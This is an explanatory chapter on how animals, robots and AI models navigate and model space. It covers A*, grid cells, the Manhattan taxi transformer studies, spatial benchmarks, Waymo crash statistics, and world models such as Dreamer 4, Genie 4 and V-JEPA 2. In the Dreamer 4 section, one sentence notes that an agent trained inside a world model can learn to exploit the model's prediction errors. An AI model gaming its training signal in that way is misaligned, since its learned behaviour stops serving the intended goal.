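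If the errors follow bell curves, finding the highest probability means minimising a sum of squared disagreements in which more reliable measurements count for more. For the corridor, the sum is (L − 50.0)² + (L − 48.8)², which is smallest when L is 49.4 m. If the typical error on the way out were half as large, the first term would count four times as much and the best estimate would be 49.76 m. A real system solves the same kind of problem with thousands of positions and landmarks.

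Simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM) has been the basis of robot navigation since the late 1980s. It gives a robot good coordinates, but it can become fragile when things move or the building no longer matches the map (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation*, 2026). It also doesn't identify which coordinates belong to "the chair beside the window".

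### Planning a route with A*

Once the robot has a map and a destination, it can search for a route in much the same way as the General Problem Solver searched for a solution. Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published the best-known method, A* (pronounced "A star"), in 1968. For each square n on the map it calculates:

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

A* scores each square by adding g, the number of moves from the start, to h, an estimate of the number of moves left. It always continues from the square with the lowest total.

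In the grid below, the robot starts at A2 and has to reach E2, moving one square at a time but not diagonally. Walls block C2 and C3. The guess h counts the moves that would be left if there were no walls. Each square shows g + h:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 + 5 | 2 + 4 | 3 + 3 | 4 + 2 | 5 + 1 |
| **2** | Start: 0 + 4 | 1 + 3 | Wall | 5 + 1 | Goal: 6 + 0 |
| **3** | 1 + 5 | 2 + 4 | Wall | 6 + 2 | 7 + 1 |
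| **4** | 2 + 6 | 3 + 5 | 4 + 4 | 5 + 3 | 6 + 2 |

A* starts towards the goal through B2, where the total is still 4, and runs into the wall. The other squares next to the ones it has explored all have totals of 6, so it continues through B1, C1 and D1 and reaches the goal in six moves. It never has to continue from the squares in row 4, because their totals are 8.

A* always finds a shortest route if h never overestimates the distance left. When it reaches the goal with a total of 6, every unfinished route has a total of at least 6, and a route's true length can't be less than its total. The condition holds here because h ignores the walls, which can only make the journey longer.

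The plan may still fail if somebody has left a trolley in C1. A robot that detects it from B1 has to turn back and go round the bottom, which takes eight more moves. Programs such as D* Lite correct the route without recalculating all of it. The robot also makes smaller corrections many times a second, comparing its position with the planned line and steering back towards it.

### Cognitive maps in animals

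In the 1940s the psychologist Edward Tolman trained rats to take a roundabout path to food. He then blocked the path and opened many others that led off in different directions. Many rats chose one that led roughly towards the food, though they had never used it. Tolman thought they had a cognitive map, an internal representation of the layout that let them find a shortcut. Critics later noted that a lamp near the food could have served as a landmark.

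Neuroscientists have since found cells that could make up such a map. A place cell, in the hippocampus, is active when the animal is in one spot. A grid cell, in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, is active at many spots, which form a regular pattern of triangles across the floor. In their review *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), Dorrell and Whittington conclude that grid cells support path integration, the animal version of dead reckoning. In one experiment they cite, researchers removed a receptor from a region near the hippocampus. This disrupted the grid cells but left other spatial cells intact, and the animals got worse at tasks that depend on tracking their own movement.

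Recording a position with repeating patterns takes fewer cells. Suppose a corridor has 60 positions, a metre apart. With one place cell for each, an animal needs 60 cells. It could instead use three groups of grid cells whose patterns repeat every 3, 4 and 5 m, which takes only 12 cells. At position 23, the active cells would be those for the remainders 2, 3 and 3, a combination that occurs nowhere else in the corridor. Moving forward one metre shifts each group by one cell, to 0, 0 and 4. The same rule works everywhere, so the animal doesn't have to learn it again for each position. Real grid spacings are not whole numbers of metres, but the principle is similar.

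Subtraction then gives the direction and distance to a goal. If the animal remembers food at position 41, with remainders 2, 1 and 1, the differences from position 23 are 0, 2 and 3, which correspond to 18 m ahead. *Using Grid Cells for Navigation* (Bush, Barry and colleagues, 2015) describes how neurons could do this even when the goal is much further away than the largest grid spacing. The animal could head straight to the goal over ground it has never crossed. But this calculation ignores walls, and *Navigating with grid and place cells in cluttered environments* suggests that place cells help by adjusting the target to lead the animal around obstacles.

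### Grid-like units in a trained network

Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, tested whether a neural network would develop something similar. They gave a network only the starting position, speed and turning of a simulated rat in a 2.2 m square arena, and trained it to keep track of the rat. After 15 seconds its average error was 16 cm, compared with 91 cm before training. About a quarter of the units in one layer (129 of 512) had become active in a grid-like pattern. Nobody had designed this pattern, and it appeared all 100 times they retrained the network.

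The researchers then built this network into an agent that learned by reinforcement to find a goal in virtual mazes. When the agent reached the goal, it stored that layer's activity and used it to remember where the goal was. When the researchers replaced this memory with the activity for another spot, the agent went straight to that spot and circled it. Silencing the most grid-like units in the memory hurt performance more than silencing other units.

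In a version of Tolman's maze, the researchers froze the grid agent's weights and opened only the door furthest out of the way. When they opened the other doors, the agent switched to the most direct route. An otherwise similar agent did not do this reliably, even though it received its exact position as place-cell activity. The grid agent also reached goals more often than the one human expert it was compared with. For one test, the agents had trained for a billion steps, about six months of simulated time.

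This is good evidence that a grid-like code can support shortcuts, but weaker evidence about why brains have one. During training, the network had to predict the activity of artificial place cells that the researchers had designed. The grid pattern also appeared only when they used certain training methods, such as switching off half the layer's units at random. Dorrell and Whittington describe a long dispute over related models, some of which produce grids only with place cells unlike those in real animals. In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026), one change to the network removed all the grid cells, but place cells still emerged.

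Banino and colleagues point out that a SLAM system needs engineers to specify the goal and program any shortcuts, whereas their agent learned to do everything from reward. But their agent moved through a simulated arena and received its speed with little error. *Deep Learning-Emerged Grid Cells-Based Bio-Inspired Navigation in Robotics* says that researchers still have to show how such networks can learn from real robots' data and handle complex physical environments.

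### Robots in unfamiliar buildings

Researchers usually score learned navigation by success weighted by path length (SPL), which *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2018) proposed. For N attempts:

SPL = (1/N) Σᵢ Sᵢ · lᵢ / max(pᵢ, lᵢ)

Sᵢ is 1 if the robot stops close enough to the goal on attempt i and 0 if it doesn't, lᵢ is the length of the shortest path, and pᵢ is the distance the robot travelled. A robot that travels 12.5 m when the shortest path is 10 m scores 10/12.5, or 0.8. If it fails on its next attempt, its average falls to 0.4.

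The 2018 paper predicted that an SPL of 0.5 would be a good score in complex buildings the robot had never seen. But a robot could get that score by always arriving after travelling twice as far as necessary, or by taking the shortest route half the time and getting lost the other half. A hospital would much prefer the first robot. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) adds that SPL doesn't penalise turning on the spot, and that scores aren't comparable between tests whose paths differ greatly in length. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) points out that the shortest path may also be slow for a robot that has trouble with tight corners.

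Wang and colleagues tested two recent systems on a wheeled robot in ten real scenes. The robot had to follow instructions such as "go towards the kitchen, and stop near the sink" without a map prepared in advance. One system was a single network that took pictures from a forward-facing camera and chose small movements, such as 25 cm forward or 15 degrees left. It succeeded 61% of the time in simulation but 22% in the real scenes. The other system used a panoramic camera to choose intermediate points, then used SLAM to build a map and drive to each one. It succeeded 66% of the time on a simulated test and 51% in the real scenes.

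This suggests that combining learning with older methods helps, but the systems also had different cameras, so we can't tell from the test how much of the difference came from the map. The simulated and real tests also used different places, and some of the real routes may have been harder. In the easiest simulations, where the robot jumps between fixed points and can't bump into anything, the best systems now succeed more than 85% of the time. They need a lot of practice. NavFoM, a recent model that Wang and colleagues list, learned from 8 million examples of navigation.

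### Driverless cars

Waymo's robotaxis are the most successful learned navigators, partly because they don't have to explore. Quartz (2026) reports that they travel only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. A car therefore mainly has to locate itself on a detailed map, follow a route, and respond to moving objects.

Waymo's own researchers published the largest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers in 2025, in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. They reported that over 56.7 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises an earlier study of 7.1 million miles, which found 55% fewer police-reported crashes.

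These comparisons are difficult because Waymo has to report even trivial bumps, while people often don't report real crashes. Three researchers, in a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, dealt with this by reading the crash reports and asking whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Their study is independent of Waymo but has not yet been peer-reviewed. These are the crashes per million miles, with motorways excluded:

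| Area | Waymo | Human drivers | Waymo crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 31 |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 25 |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 6 |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 2 |
| **All four** | **1.28** | **4.06** | **64** |

Waymo's overall rate is 68% lower than the human rate. Los Angeles counts for much more of the human total than of Waymo's, but weighting the human rates by where Waymo drove only changes the difference to about 67%. Two crashes in Austin are too few to support a conclusion. The injury rate was 81% lower, but nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. None of the crashes was fatal, but at the human rate only about one fatal crash would have been expected over that distance, so the absence of deaths is weak evidence about the risk of death.

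Waymo has records from more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. That much driving makes the figures for rare crashes more reliable, though they still come from the company itself.

The human averages include drunk and distracted drivers, so a lower rate doesn't show that Waymo drives better than a careful person. The results also don't apply to other companies. Cruise, a competitor, stopped driverless operation in October 2023, the month one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

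A licensed driver can rent a car in a foreign city and drive away with only a road map. Waymo prepares each new area in advance, and people can help its cars remotely. Its fleet has driven roughly 180,000 times as far as a typical learner does before passing the test. We therefore can't tell from the cars' safety record how well a machine would find its way through a place that nobody had mapped for it.

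## Whether general models understand space

A general model such as GPT-6 Astra gets whatever spatial ability it has from the text, images and video in its training data. Nobody gives it a street map, as Waymo does for its cars, or builds SLAM or grid cells into it. Much of its ability could be local guesswork. A model that has read thousands of directions through Manhattan might learn that taxis heading north from a certain corner usually turn left. It could then combine many such patterns into a good route without anything like the cognitive map that Tolman attributed to his rats.

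On familiar routes, a map and a good set of habits give the same answers, so a test that tells them apart has to leave those routes. A detour takes the traveller somewhere the habits do not cover, while a map still shows a way to the goal. A shortcut requires joining two places by a path the traveller has never taken. A change of viewpoint is a similar test. Suppose you are facing north and a lamp is 2 m to your left and 3 m ahead. If you turn to face east, the lamp is 3 m to your left and 2 m behind you. Anyone who knows where the lamp is can work this out for any direction, but someone who remembers only "ahead on the left" is wrong as soon as they turn.

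### The Manhattan taxi experiment

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and generated routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections. They wrote each route as a line of text giving the start, the destination and then a compass direction for every move. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to predict the next direction without ever showing them the map. One network learned from the shortest routes, another from the shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third from 91 million routes made of random turns.

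All three did very well by the usual measures. Nearly 100% of their top-ranked next moves were legal, and 96% to 99% of their complete routes between new pairs of places were valid. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues then forced detours. At each move, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal one, always leaving some way to reach the destination. This is the share of routes that stayed valid:

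| Chance of a detour at each move | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on shortest routes with altered lengths | Trained on random wanderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged nearly 40 moves. With a 1% chance of a detour at each move, about a third of routes that long would include at least one. The share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, so the network seems to have failed on most of the routes with a detour.

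They also tried to draw the map that the third network's routes implied. A program fitted streets to 6,400 of its routes, adding a false street only when it could not otherwise explain a route. The resulting map had streets labelled "north-west" that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. For comparison, they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate. The map from those routes was much closer to the real Manhattan, so the network's mistakes were not just random. But this network was the only one that coped well with detours, even when half its moves were overruled, and it is hard to see how it could have done so without a proper map.

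### Two routes to the same place

The other evidence against the networks came from a test of whether they treat two routes to the same place as equivalent from that point on. Suppose a street has four junctions in a row, A, B, C and D from west to east, and a taxi can only drive along it. From A, the routes "east" and "east, east, west" both end at B. A taxi that has taken either route now has the same options. It can go "east, east" to reach D, but it can't go "east, east, east".

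A network that counts moves east but ignores moves west would place the second taxi at C, even though both taxis are at B. It would then reject "east, east" because that would run off the end of the street. Checking only the next move would not reveal the mistake, because a taxi can go east or west from both B and C.

Vafa and colleagues applied this test to pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection and had the same destination. A network accepted a continuation if it gave every move in it a probability above 1%, and it passed if it accepted the same continuations after both routes. The networks trained on the two kinds of shortest route scored 10% and 5%, and the one trained on random wanderings scored 50%. A companion test used routes to different places and measured how often the network found the continuations possible after only one of them, such as "east, east", which separates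 B from C. The random-wandering network found nearly all of these, while the others found 20% and 24%.

A high share of legal next moves can be weak evidence that a model keeps track of the board. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, played until the board is full. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, though it keeps no record of the board.

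### Reading a map from inside a network

Other researchers have looked for maps in the numbers that a network computes as it runs. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of places through Meta's Llama-2 models and recorded the internal activity at the last token of each name. They then fitted a linear probe, which predicts latitude and longitude as weighted sums of these numbers:

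Ŷ = AW

Each row of A holds the activity for one place, W holds the fitted weights, and Ŷ holds the predicted coordinates. If the probe also works for places not used to fit it, the activity contains information about location. *More than Correlation* (2023) reports similar results for two other language models, and its probes had low errors on places not used to fit them.

But the researchers choose the probe's weights, W, and the model may never combine its activations in that way. Learning about snow, fjords and Norwegian surnames helps a model predict text about Oslo. A probe can combine these associations into a fair guess at Oslo's latitude even if nothing in the network depends on latitude.

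Researchers can test whether a network uses the information it contains by changing that information and seeing how the output changes. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, did this with a network that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Their probe could read the position of the discs from the network's activity. They then altered the activity until the probe's output showed a board with one square changed. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, so it was using the information the probe had read.

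Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, tried the same approach on the taxi network trained on random wanderings. They found a distinct pattern of activity for nearly every intersection. With a taxi one move from its goal, they replaced the pattern for its position with the pattern for another intersection next to the goal. The network then chose the correct move for the new position in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 8% when they used random intersections. They also found a "goal compass", which records the direction of the destination, typically to within about 18 degrees. When they removed it, the moves remained legal, but the taxi became much worse at reaching distant goals.

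This network evidently had a good map and used it. Beckmann and colleagues trace its errors to how it stores the map. It represents thousands of intersections in a small part of its internal activity, so their patterns overlap. This usually does little harm, because intersections that allow the same moves have similar patterns, so a move that is legal at the wrong intersection is often legal at the right one too. But the pattern for the true position weakens when the taxi has made many moves and is still far from its goal. The network can then mistake the taxi's position and choose a move that is possible only somewhere else. The journeys that produced the tangled map were typically at least 32 moves long, whereas the training journeys started about 9 moves from their goals.

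When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position after every move, the share of journeys with no illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the score on the same-place test from 52% to 69%. In all 146 pairs of routes they inspected from that test, including the 94 that failed, the network's activity showed the correct shared intersection for both routes. The failures came later, on the long and unusual journeys that the continuations produced.

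Their defence of this network is convincing, but a network with a perfect map can still go wrong if it loses track of its position. The defence also doesn't extend to the networks trained on the shortest routes, from which they could reliably read only 13% to 17% of intersections. Those networks seem to lack a good map, as their performance on detours suggested. Random wanderings probably teach more because they approach each intersection from many sides. The training goal also matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) used the same random wanderings but also trained a network to predict its own next internal state, which raised the score on the same-place test to 71%.

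Even the random-wandering network may not use all the information that can be read from it. A probe could predict the latitude and longitude of its intersections almost perfectly, but Beckmann and colleagues do not claim that the network uses those coordinates to navigate.

### Orbits without gravity

A map that a model can use for only one task is less valuable than one it can apply to others. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with planets. They trained a network on ten million simulated solar systems, showing it only positions at regular intervals, and it learned to predict later positions almost perfectly. Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits from their shapes. Isaac Newton went further and explained the shapes by a force:

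F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The researchers gave the network the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our own solar system and trained it to predict the rest. A network that had already learned something like Newton's law should have needed few examples, but this one predicted the forces poorly. They then trained it on forces from thousands of solar systems and had a program search for a formula that fitted its predictions. The program found a different, meaningless law in each of five samples. In one, the force depended on cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and not on distance. The same program recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

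Vafa and colleagues got similar results in a small test of OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models' training text surely included Newton's law. But when the researchers gave them an orbit and a few of its force values, without saying that the values were forces, most of their predictions for the remaining values were poor.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute part of the network's failure to its tokens. Each coordinate fell into one of 7,000 bins, and neighbouring bins started with unrelated numbers, so the network had to learn which positions were close together. They used ordinary coordinates instead and added noise during training for stability. A probe could then read the dimensions of the ellipse from the activity of a network given the previous 100 positions, and the gravitational force almost perfectly from that of a network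 given only two. The network with the longer history predicted better, so selecting for accurate prediction alone would not favour Newton's method over Kepler's. These are again probe results on a simplified problem, and they don't show that the network would apply the force to a new task.

### Tests of current models

The taxi and orbit networks are small and each cover only one subject. Outsiders usually can't examine the internals of the leading general models, so the evidence about those models comes mainly from their answers and actions.

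Apple's *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (2024) introduced SPACE, a set of tasks based on research into how animals and people find their way and handle shapes. The best models of 2024 did little better than chance on important tasks about large spaces, even when they could see a map. *Thinking in Space* (2024) introduced VSI-Bench, with more than 5,000 questions about videos of indoor spaces. Writing out their reasoning did not help the models of the time, but producing a cognitive map before answering made them better at judging distances. *MindCube* (2025) tests whether a model can infer the layout of a place, including objects out of sight, from a few views. The biggest improvement came from having the model produce a map and reason from it, while showing it extra intermediate views did not help. Since producing a map helped so much, these models were probably not already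 using an equally good one.

The tests of 2026 are more varied. *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (2026) describes scenes in words, so poor visual perception can't explain a wrong answer. *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026) uses a task that requires imagining shapes. In *OVO-S-Bench* (2026), models answer questions about a place while a video of it is still playing. *Show, Don't Tell* (2026) covers a broad range of skills and lets models answer in text or by producing a picture. In *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), models solve 125 kinds of puzzle by clicking and dragging on a screen, such as getting a sofa round the corner of a corridor.

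| Test | Humans | Model | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* | 74% | Qwen3-VL-32B (best open model) | 51% |
| *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* | 79% | GPT-5.2 | 50% |
| *OVO-S-Bench* | 92% | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% |
| *Show, Don't Tell* | 88% | GPT-5.4 | 61% |
| Ding and colleagues | 94% | GPT-6 Astra | 74% |

Some of the human scores slightly overstate human ability. On *OVO-S-Bench*, the people who scored 92% could rewatch the video, while those who had to answer as it played scored 87%. Ding and colleagues used three members of their own team as the human players, though those three had not built or checked the puzzles.

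Models trail people most on tasks where a cognitive map would help most. In *Show, Don't Tell*, the best model was 51 points behind people on questions that require taking another viewpoint, compared with 27 points overall. *OVO-S-Bench* identifies the main difficulty as combining what the camera has shown into a layout that does not depend on the camera's position.

Astra's failures were also concentrated in particular kinds of puzzle. Ding and colleagues gave each model three versions of every puzzle. People solved all three versions 85% of the time, close to the 83% expected if a person with a 94% success rate made mistakes at random (0.94³). If Astra's mistakes were also random, it would have solved all three versions 41% of the time, but it did so 58% of the time. It did worst on puzzles where objects or people move over time, solving 52% of them.

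Not all of these failures show a lack of spatial understanding. Misreading the picture caused 57% of the failures of the three best models, Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Seeing a new picture after each action often didn't correct the mistake. Three other models whose reasoning could be inspected usually made the decisive error within the first two steps, and abandoned it in only 7.5% of failed attempts. They described details that were not on the screen in 74% of the failed attempts. Another AI model assigned these labels, and one researcher agreed with 92% of a sample of 50.

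### Following spoken or written directions

Directions such as "go past the stairs, take the second door on the left and stop by the sink" test a different combination of skills. A robot has to match the words to things it can see, keep track of which steps it has completed, and recognise where to stop. If the directions are spoken, it also has to hear them correctly, since mistaking "left" for "past" would send it the wrong way.

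None of this necessarily requires a map, because whoever gave the directions has already planned the route. Good local guesses may be enough until the second door is locked, or someone tells the robot to return to the start by a quicker route. Success at following directions is therefore only weak evidence of a cognitive map. Machines still follow directions unreliably in real buildings, where the better of the two systems that Wang and colleagues tested succeeded only about half the time.

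General models may not need special training to compete at such tasks. Ding and colleagues cite work by Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), who turned navigation and other physical tasks into computer applications. A general agent that could operate ordinary software then did better than models designed for physical tasks.

### Whether the gap is closing

The gap between models and people has narrowed, though most of these tests differ too much to show a trend. The clearest comparison comes from the task in *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models*, where people score about 79%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, scored 36%. GPT-5.2 later reached 50%, which cut the gap from 43 points to 29.

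Size helps, but it is a poor guide to spatial ability. On Ding and colleagues' puzzles, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 solved 6% with 27 billion weights and 31% with 2.4 trillion, while Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, solved only 32%. Extra reasoning made a larger difference to some models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 went from 30% at its lowest reasoning setting to 74% at its highest, and Astra from 67% to 83%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash hardly improved. These figures come from one version of each puzzle, so they are less precise than the main results. *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* also concludes that reasoning helps more than size on complex spatial problems.

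Training on spatial data can narrow the gap at much lower cost. Ding and colleagues trained a 9-billion-weight model on 55,000 worked solutions to their puzzles, and its success rate rose from 1.6% to 33.1%, slightly above Kimi K3's. Much of that gain could come from practice on similar puzzles, since the same programs generated the training and test puzzles. But the model also improved by 6 to 20 points on seven other tests, so it learned something about space that it could use elsewhere. On VSI-Bench, its score rose from 50.5% to 60.4%, though its additional training included no videos of real rooms. However, *Show, Don't Tell* finds that models with specialised spatial training improve at some geometric skills while remaining weak at others.

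These scores probably exaggerate how far models lag behind people at spatial tasks in general. Ding and colleagues kept only puzzles that people find easy, and researchers have little reason to publish a new test that models already pass. The scores also leave out what a model can do by writing software, such as Astra's route-finding program in ARC-AGI-3. A model that can record a layout correctly can let a program plan the route, even if the model can't picture the place from another viewpoint.

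## Predicting and acting in the physical world

A route planner can treat a building as fixed, but a robot that works in the kitchen has to move things and needs to predict how they will respond. A world model makes these predictions. Given a situation and an action, it estimates what will happen next. Some networks learn one implicitly, as the taxi network learned its map of Manhattan. Robot engineers often train one deliberately and use it in a loop:

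1. Encode the camera picture as numbers that describe the situation.
2. Propose several sequences of actions.
3. Predict where each sequence would lead.
4. Compare each prediction with the goal.
5. Carry out the first action of the best sequence, look again, and start over.

Suppose a robot has to slide a mug to a coffee machine's spout 30 cm to the right, with a sugar bowl halfway between them. The robot can slide the mug 10 cm at a time. If it looks only one move ahead, sliding the mug right seems best, because that leaves 20 cm to go, but the next slide to the right would hit the bowl. If it looks five moves ahead, it can find a way round the bowl by sliding the mug once towards the front of the counter, three times to the right, then once towards the back. Looking further ahead takes more computation, since four possible directions give 1,024 sequences of five moves and about a million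 of ten.

In the last step of the loop, the robot looks again and plans from where the mug actually is, in case something unexpected has happened. If the counter is wet and the first slide carries the mug 14 cm, a robot that keeps to its original plan will leave the mug 4 cm from the spout.

### Practising inside the model

The Dreamer programs practice inside a world model instead of using it to plan each move. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes an early version, the first program to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch without human examples. To get a diamond, a player has to gather materials, make a series of better tools and dig, in a world that is different every time. But this version learned by playing the real game for up to 100 million steps, and a physical robot that learned this way would break many things.

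Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained a successor, Dreamer 4, without letting it play. It had only 2,541 hours of recorded human play, including the mouse and keyboard actions. The network first learned to predict the next frame from the earlier frames and the player's action. It then learned to copy the players and to predict when they would complete a task. Finally, it practised by reinforcement learning inside its own predictions.

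In 1,000 hour-long games in new worlds, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time and an iron one 29% of the time. It found diamonds in 0.7% of games, or about seven. Experienced people take 20 minutes on average to find one. The practice helped, since a version that only copied the players did worse, especially on the harder items. But an agent that practises this way can learn to exploit the model's mistakes. For example, if the model sometimes wrongly predicts that stone will turn into diamond, the agent might learn to dig at random. Dreamer 4's training limits this by penalising behaviour that strays too far from what it learned from the players.

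Hafner and colleagues also had a person try 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, inside Dreamer 4's predicted world. The person could do 14 of them, compared with 5 in the best rival model, which tended to add large structures that nobody had built. But Dreamer 4 uses only the last 9.6 seconds, so something that has been out of sight for longer may have changed when the player looks back. Items in the player's inventory also sometimes turn into other items.

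Most videos on the web do not record which muscles or buttons produced the movement they show. When Hafner and colleagues removed the record of actions from all but 100 hours of their recordings, their model kept 85% of the improvement in picture accuracy that the full set of actions gave. A model could therefore learn much of what it needs from ordinary video, with only a little data from a robot.

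### Worlds that people can walk through

A second kind of world model generates video that responds to its user. In *Genie 3*, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) announced a Google DeepMind model that turns a text prompt into a scene the user can explore at 24 frames a second, and said the scene stays consistent for a few minutes. In the first public version, scenes stopped after 60 seconds, according to Google's *Project Genie*. Genie 4 followed on 27 October 2026 and adds sound and characters who can talk. It also lets users change the scene as they explore it, a feature Google had shown with Genie 3 but left out of the first public version.

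Reports differ on how long a Genie 4 world lasts. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model* gives two minutes of consistency, double the limit of Genie 3, while Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* gives "a few minutes" of continuous interaction. Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始 探索中の編集や環境音・会話の生成に対応* (2026) reports that the version subscribers received on 18 November runs for about one minute and that Genie 3 can now run for three. Some figures describe how long a scene stays consistent and others how long Google lets a session run, so Genie 4 isn't necessarily less stable than Genie 3.

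Google DeepMind publishes no error rate for Genie 4's physics, but it acknowledges that objects can shift or change over time, particularly after several edits or when the user moves around. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 200 works on world models and finds similar problems across the field: objects vanish, geometry drifts, collisions go wrong, and identical actions produce different results. It attributes these problems to training, which teaches a model what usually comes next in a video rather than the physical laws behind it.

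They also found that only 6 of 163 systems let another program read the state or physical properties of an object. An ordinary simulator can report that a mug is 4 cm from the edge of a table, whereas a video generator only shows a mug near the edge. Training a robot in a generated world therefore requires some other way to judge whether each attempt succeeded.

In one experiment, Gemini 4 Argon writes a plan for a robot and passes each step to Genie 4 as a caption. In the demonstration that Mynavi News describes, a simulated humanoid robot plays checkers. The captions describe what should happen, so Genie 4's video could show a perfect move that the robot's real motors could not make. Google DeepMind calls such simulated worlds "a key stepping stone on the path to AGI". TechRadar's *Google says its new Genie 4 model is a 'key stepping stone'* objects that convincing fake worlds do not show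 that an AI understands the real one. The objection is fair, but an imperfect simulation is still useful for training if agents that practise in it do better outside it, as Dreamer 4 did in Minecraft. The Genie 4 announcement includes no such result for robots.

### Predicting features instead of pixels

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks predicting every pixel wastes effort. A model given video of a ball rolling past a tree should predict the ball's path, but it can't predict how each leaf will flutter and doesn't need to. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), predicts features, the numbers a network uses to summarise a picture. His company AMI Labs is now developing such models.

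Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a large model on more than a million hours of video. They hid parts of each video. One network, the encoder, computed features of the visible parts, and another used them to predict the features of the hidden parts. If the encoder gave every video the same features, the predictions could always be correct without the model learning anything about the videos. To avoid this, the target features came from a second copy of the encoder that changed only slowly.

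A second training stage used 62 hours of video of a robot arm, and taught the model how each movement changes the features. The robot could then choose actions a by minimising

E(a) = ‖P(a; s, z) − z_goal‖₁

Here z holds the features of the current picture, s is the position of the gripper, P predicts the features after the actions, and z_goal comes from a photograph of the desired result. The double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. With two features, a prediction of (0.2, 0.9) and a goal of (0.5, 0.8) would give 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. The program samples hundreds of actions, keeps the best, samples more like them, and repeats this ten times.

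Assran and colleagues tried this on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns by copying demonstrations. Each figure below covers 20 attempts:

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
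| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

The samples are too small for fine comparisons. For example, the robot apparently succeeded far more often at picking up and placing a box than at grasping one, even though placing a box requires grasping it first. But V-JEPA 2 did much better than Octo on nearly every task. It also beat a model that plans by generating video. With both planning only one action ahead, that model took four minutes to choose each action, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds.

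The 18 actions in a pick-and-place attempt take 16 seconds each, or nearly five minutes in total. People also did some of the planning by giving the robot photographs of two intermediate stages, the object in the gripper and the object near its destination, so the robot only had to look one action ahead. If such a robot had only a picture of the mug under the spout, it could easily push the mug into the sugar bowl. Assran and colleagues also had to try several camera positions by hand to find one that worked, and they report that errors build up as the model predicts further ahead.

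Other researchers have since built on this design. *Slot-JEPA* (2026), which organises the features by object, succeeded on 86.1% of its tasks with a simulated arm, compared with 35.2% for an updated V-JEPA 2. Nearly half of that gain came from a better predictor, which raised the older model's score to 58.3% by itself. *RoboJEPA* (2026) instead trains the predictor on a much larger collection of robot demonstrations.

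*I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) measures how quickly models' predictions get worse on a type of robot they weren't trained on. It uses R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. The best of three models scored 0.97 after one step and more than 0.90 after 20. The worst fell from 0.45 to −1.79 in four steps. These scores compare predicted features with actual features, so a model could score well while leaving out something that matters, such as whether a mug is full.

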